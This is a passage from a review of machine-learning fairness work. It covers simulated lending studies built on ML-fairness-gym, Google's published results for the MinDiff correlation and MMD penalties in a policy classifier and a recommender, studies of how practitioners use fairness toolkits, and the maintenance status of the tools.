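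She and her colleagues defend simulation as a way to answer "what-if" questions. Checking its predictions directly would require deploying many versions of a system, including some likely to harm people, which would be hard to justify. They argue that a developer can instead vary the uncertain assumptions and see which ones matter.

They did this for lending with 768 configurations, which varied the bank's rule, how heavily it weighed defaults, how many points borrowers gained or lost, and how random the score changes were. The choice between maximizing profit and equalizing TPRs explained about 77% of the variation in long-term unfairness, while the points lost by defaulting explained only 1.4%. The profit-maximizing bank was fairer. A developer could reasonably spend time on the lending rule instead of the exact penalty for default.

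This is a useful check, but the finding about profit-maximizing banks is narrower than it sounds because the researchers measured only how far the gap in approval rates rose above its starting level. A bank that began with a large gap and kept it would do well on this measure. The researchers note that their result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues, but this agreement is weak evidence that either result is realistic, since they took their lending dynamics from earlier work that included Liu and colleagues' model.

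### Later simulations

Several later papers use the gym's environments to test new reinforcement-learning methods. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) used lending, infectious disease and attention allocation, and made the last two harder. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) created 64 variants of the lending and attention allocation environments for each experiment. The gym's developers had decided against leaderboards because different ideas of fairness are hard to compare. A method that does well in these environments can handle the feedback they simulate, but real lending may work differently.

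Other researchers have changed the assumptions about applicants. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates lending to people who can stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. In *Simulating Eutopia*, by Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), each approval makes a group more likely to apply again, and wealthier groups apply more often. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose initial differences are based on census data, with the men starting out wealthier.

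The researchers trained lenders with different fairness penalties. With a penalty on the TPR gap, the final wealth gap between men and women was about 1,087 in the model's units, only slightly below the 1,181 left by a lender that only maximized profit. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, so the penalty stopped having much effect. But men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. A penalty on the wealth gap itself reduced it to about 47, while the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

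Palit and colleagues see this as a way to avoid the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described. Their simulation does show that equal TPRs can miss people who have stopped applying. However, borrowers in their model lose no wealth when they default, so lending to people who can't repay doesn't hurt them. Equal TPRs caused harm through such defaults in the earlier lending models, and *Simulating Eutopia* doesn't test whether the wealth penalty would prevent that harm. The result also depended on the learning method. When the lender used a standard algorithm that didn't account for applicants' reactions, the same penalty left an average gap of 745, with very large variation between runs.

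Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, stayed closer to the original lending model and reached a more favourable conclusion about fairness. They simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit-score data on Black and white consumers. Each simulated bank balanced its own losses against the refusal rate for Black applicants, the worse-off group. After one round of score changes, banks that gave fairness little or no weight did worse than a fairer bank on at least one of these measures and better on neither.

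This happened because some applicants just below the bank's usual threshold repaid their loans and came back as better customers. The more points they gained by repaying, the further it made sense to lower the threshold. With a gain of 37.5 points, the least fair policy that no other policy beat had a threshold of about 620 for Black applicants, compared with 655 for a bank that ignored fairness. With a gain of 150 points, the least fair such policy had a threshold of about 550.

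When Valdrighi and colleagues asked the bank to equalize refusal rates instead, its advantage disappeared, because it equalized them partly by refusing more white applicants. In another test, they assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending to more Black applicants then lowered that group's average chance of repaying, but it made the bank's later decisions more accurate, since the bank could correctly refuse the people who had defaulted. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have counted this as an improvement.

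Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) recommend monitoring fairness once a system is in use, because models of a population are rarely perfect. Developers can then correct or retrain the system if people respond differently than they did in the simulation.

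## Results in Google products and use outside Google

Google published results from its own products in three 2019 papers. Its researchers tested the correlation and MMD penalties, which became MinDiff, on classifiers and recommender systems that Google was then running.

### A policy classifier

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes work on a classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product's policy. Google takes action against items that score above a threshold, so a false positive penalizes a user who did nothing wrong. The researchers did not name the product or the two groups of users they studied.

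Google's raters could score only a small sample of the items. Several raters scored each item in the sample, and the classifier learned to predict their average score. Few users had shared their demographic details, so the researchers had too little data to check intersectional slices.

The original classifier was a linear model. On data sampled in proportion to usage, its false positive rate for Group 1 was 5.3 times the rate for users outside that group. For Group 2, the ratio was 2.18. The classifier also seemed to miss fewer violations from these groups, although the data were limited.

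Part of the gap came from differences in the items. Among items that followed the policy, those from the affected group more often had ratings close to the threshold, which suggests that the human raters were unsure about them too. A classifier will probably make more mistakes on such items, no matter who posted them.

To allow for this, the researchers devised a metric called conditional equality, which compares FPRs only among items that share some property. The gap is

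$$\text{gap} = \sum_a p_a\,[\text{FPR}_1(a) - \text{FPR}_0(a)]$$

where FPR₁(*a*) and FPR₀(*a*) are the two groups' false positive rates among items whose property has the value *a*, and *p*ₐ is the weight given to that value. The weights can be equal, or they can follow how common each value is in the group of concern. The researchers chose the average human rating as the property, treating it as a measure of how hard an item is to judge.

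Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of clearly harmless items and 20% of borderline ones, whichever group they come from. If 10% of group A's harmless items are borderline and 40% of group B's are, the false positive rates are 2.9% for group A and 8.6% for group B. Group B's overall rate is about three times group A's, even though the gap conditional on item type is zero.

This adjustment is only as reliable as the raters' judgments. If they rate group B's items as borderline because they misread its dialect, the metric treats their bias as difficulty. The gap then disappears from the results, even though group B's users still lose harmless items three times as often. Beutel and colleagues assumed that the ratings were unbiased and said this was hard to check.

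If the researchers had instead compared items with the same use case, a classifier could have passed despite doing badly on a use case that one group favours. The conditional gap helps show how much of a disparity comes from the classifier, but the ordinary FPR is closer to what users experience, so both are worth reporting.

The researchers then tried several changes to the classifier, training each version ten times and averaging the results. These are the FPR ratios:

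| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 1.04 | not given |
| Neural network with correlation penalty | 1.05 | 1.11 |

The figures of 5.3 and 2.18 come from a separate measurement and aren't the starting point for this table.

Most of the improvement for Group 1 came from using a larger model. A neural network with one hidden layer cut the ratio from 2.62 to 1.44 before the researchers applied any fairness method, and also lowered Group 1's own false positive rate. Adversarial training and the correlation penalty then did about equally well. The researchers preferred the penalty because it made training more stable.

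Group 2's ratio also fell, but its members were no better off. Switching to the neural network raised the FPR for both Group 2 and other users. The researchers then added a penalty for each group, which brought Group 2's ratio down to 1.11 without lowering its FPR, so the classifier must have made more mistakes about everyone else. Beutel and colleagues acknowledged the problem and called for work on improving accuracy as well as narrowing the gap between groups.

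A penalty for Group 1 alone barely helped Group 2, whose ratio moved from 1.37 to 1.31. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1.25, without explanation, for what seems to be the same network before the penalty.) A developer should therefore measure each group separately, even after fixing a gap for one.

### A recommender system

A false positive rate (FPR) doesn't suit a recommender system, which ranks items instead of comparing each score with a threshold. A score of 0.6 can put an item at the top of the list or near the bottom, depending on the other items' scores.

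In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) used pairwise accuracy, the probability that a clicked item ranks above another relevant item that the user didn't click. They compared items with similar engagement after the click, such as time spent or purchases, so that the metric wouldn't reward clickbait.

Pairwise accuracy can still miss a bias. Suppose a system ranks three items from group A and three from group B differently for two users, and each user clicks the item in fourth place. The first user's click is on an A item, below two other A items and one B item. The second user's is on a B item, below all three A items. The accuracy is 40% both times, because the clicked item ranks above two of the other five, but only the second ranking puts every A item ahead of every B item.

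Inter-group pairwise accuracy counts only pairs from different groups. In this example it is 67% for the clicked A item, which ranks above two of the three B items, and 0% for the clicked B item. Intra-group pairwise accuracy counts only pairs from the same group.

Ordinary click records are a poor basis for these metrics, since users can't click items they never see and tend to click whatever is at the top. The researchers therefore ran a randomized experiment on a small share of queries. They picked two relevant items at random, showed them in second and third place in random order, and recorded any click. They used half of the resulting pairs for the training penalty and half for evaluation.

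They were concerned about a subgroup that made up about 0.2% of all items, and again they didn't name the subgroup or the product. The table gives the advantage of items outside the subgroup, which is their pairwise accuracy divided by the subgroup's, minus one.

| Pairs compared | Original system | With correlation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

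The penalty almost closed the inter-group gap it targeted, partly because accuracy fell for items outside the subgroup, to about the level they had when compared with one another. Beutel and colleagues suggest that the original system had gained accuracy by exploiting the difference between the groups.

The intra-group gap widened slightly. This may matter less than it seems, because the subgroup's items were harder to tell apart. When the researchers removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference.

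The penalty also led the system to rank subgroup items first more often than users' clicks would justify. When users saw one item from each group, they usually clicked the subgroup's item less often, and the original system had ranked the items roughly in line with those preferences. The researchers considered the change a reasonable tradeoff for making sure that people interested in the subgroup's items could find them.

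In most live experiments, overall engagement was neutral, so the penalty seems to have done Google little harm. But the subgroup is so small that overall engagement would hardly change even if the people who wanted those items were much better served, so it can't show much about the benefits. The figures in the table come from one test model, chosen at random from several.

The metric is also limited to the ranking stage. An earlier stage selects the relevant items from the whole collection, and the researchers assumed that this selection was fair. If that stage left out most of the subgroup's items, inter-group accuracy could still be equal for the items that remained.

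### Correlation and MMD in production

Prost and colleagues compared the correlation penalty with MMD on a production classifier that penalizes items scoring above a threshold. They set the threshold for a fixed TPR, so neither version could reduce its false positives by flagging fewer items. The FPR ratio between the protected group and the majority was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with MMD. Neither penalty harmed performance on the main task.

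MMD was clearly better here, but the paper gives no ratio for the classifier without a penalty, so readers can't tell how much either penalty helped. A ratio of 2.82 is still a large disparity.

With the correlation penalty, the ratio was 1.05 for Group 1 in the policy classifier and 5.22 here. The researchers may have measured the two ratios differently, but a result from one product won't necessarily carry over to another.

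Prost and colleagues also tried MMD on a production recommender system. The correlation penalty had cut the total gap in pairwise accuracy by 60%, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65%, leaving it about 86% smaller than in the original system. Online experiments again showed a neutral effect on overall performance.

### How much the published figures reveal

Google withheld the absolute error rates for its policy classifier and the absolute accuracy figures for its recommender, citing the sensitivity of the tests. The harm to users is hard to judge without these figures, because the ratios don't show how large the gaps in false positive rate were. Readers also can't tell how many people an improvement affected, or whether a group had complained of unfair treatment.

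Most users hadn't shared their demographic details, so the researchers measured fairness on those who had, and these people may differ from the rest of their group. More openness about error rates wouldn't have solved this problem.

Google's own employees made all these measurements, and nobody outside the company can repeat them without its data and models. The experiments seem careful, since averaging over ten training runs reduces the effect of chance and showing random pairs of items avoids much of the bias in ordinary click data. They are decent evidence that the penalties can narrow a gap in a real product, but they provide little information about how much users gained.

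They also don't show whether MinDiff works in very large models, where Veldanda and colleagues found it had little effect. The policy classifier had a single hidden layer, and the paper doesn't report its size.

In their 2020 announcement of MinDiff, Prost and Beutel wrote that Google had launched improvements "across several classifiers" that moderate content quality. They didn't name the classifiers or give results for them. They gave hate-speech detection and age-appropriate filtering as examples of how Google uses classifiers, but didn't say whether MinDiff had changed either one.

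### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

Outside studies have looked mainly at whether practitioners can use fairness toolkits. Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning practitioners about toolkits such as Fairness Indicators and Aequitas, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025). They concluded that the toolkits needed to be easier to use and to fit better into existing workflows.

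Participants in that study worked through a simulated scenario and reviewed results the researchers had prepared. The study therefore tested whether people could understand a toolkit's output, but not whether they could run an evaluation themselves.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed 11 practitioners using IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, rather than Google's tools. All of them had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Their task was to build a model that would help a school decide which students needed tutoring, using records of about 650 students in Portugal. The participants explored both toolkits for about half an hour, then tried to apply one of them while explaining their thinking aloud.

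Most of them made a basic mistake before they opened a toolkit. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This often fails because other features can reveal the same information, a possibility none of the seven considered.

The toolkits also influenced how people defined the problem. Of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. MinDiff could have the same effect, since it works most reliably for classifiers with two categories.

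Most participants copied their code from the toolkit's examples. Only one tried to work out how the choice of metric or sensitive feature would affect the students. Copying examples would also be risky with Google's tools, because the MinDiff tutorial uses untuned settings.

The sample was small, and the participants had little time to learn. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, which 71 people started and 21 finished. Of the 24 who answered a question about time pressure, 14 said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organization had a defined process for dealing with fairness. People who answer such a survey are probably more interested in fairness than most developers, so the share with such a process may be lower among developers overall.

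Ten of the 11 interviewees said a toolkit must fit into their existing workflow before they could adopt it, and eight noticed that Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Google's tools have a similar advantage for teams that already use TensorFlow, but the MinDiff library works only with TensorFlow models.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, found that practitioners knew little about fairness toolkits before 2022 and have engaged with them more since. However, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that fairness checks still relied heavily on ad hoc methods and varied widely between projects. Both findings could hold if more developers now know the tools but few companies require them.

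*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) examined 95 studies and judged most of their methods to be far from ready for industrial use. Most of the studies were purely academic, and the work from 40 of them wasn't openly available. The review covers fairness work in general, so it can't show how many companies use Google's tools.

### Whether the tools are still maintained

Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, studied about 60 open-source fairness tool projects on GitHub and found that 53% became inactive within three years. Projects with ties to industry or other non-academic organizations were the most consistently active.

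Google's backing didn't keep the MinDiff library going. Google created its GitHub repository in October 2020, and the last change came less than two and a half years later. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as archived, which means that it is read-only. These are the index's records for all three tools:

| Tool | Last change | Date of record | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
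| Fairness Indicators | 29 April 2025 | May 2025 | 349 |
| MinDiff library | 6 March 2023 | September 2025 | 42 |
| ML-fairness-gym | 8 March 2023 | April 2025 | 314 |

GitHub stars are a rough sign of interest, since users add them to projects they like or want to follow. The MinDiff library's low star count probably understates the method's influence, because researchers can use the method as a baseline by writing the penalty themselves.

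TensorFlow's *Module* documentation still describes the MinDiff library, at version 0.1.7.1, so a developer could easily start using it without realizing that Google has stopped updating it. That developer would have to deal with any bugs or conflicts with newer versions of TensorFlow. ML-fairness-gym's own description on Ecosyste.ms includes the warning that it is "not an officially supported Google product". The project's only listed update after the first release adapted it to a newer version of OpenAI Gym.

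Fairness Indicators has lasted longer. Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/tensorflow/fairness-indicators* page listed a release from around June 2025. Recent versions, from 0.44 to 0.47, mainly kept the tool compatible with newer versions of TensorFlow and Python, according to release notes copied by Safety, a service that checks software packages for vulnerabilities.

Use outside Google seems modest. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 2,085 downloads of Fairness Indicators in the previous month and only four public repositories that depended on it. Neither number is a count of users, because automated systems can download a package repeatedly and a company's private code wouldn't appear among the dependent repositories.

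Use of Fairness Indicators inside Google is harder to judge. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms says that many Google products actively use the tool, but this wording may be old, since the same sentence appears in a TensorFlow guide that still calls the tool a beta release. The description presents Fairness Indicators as a tool for classifiers, so developers could use it to test a filter that screens a chatbot's answers, but it isn't designed to evaluate the answers themselves.

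Fairlearn, one of the toolkits that Deng and colleagues tested, has had more recent releases. The Python package site piwheels lists new versions in October 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft started Fairlearn, and volunteers and other contributors now maintain it.
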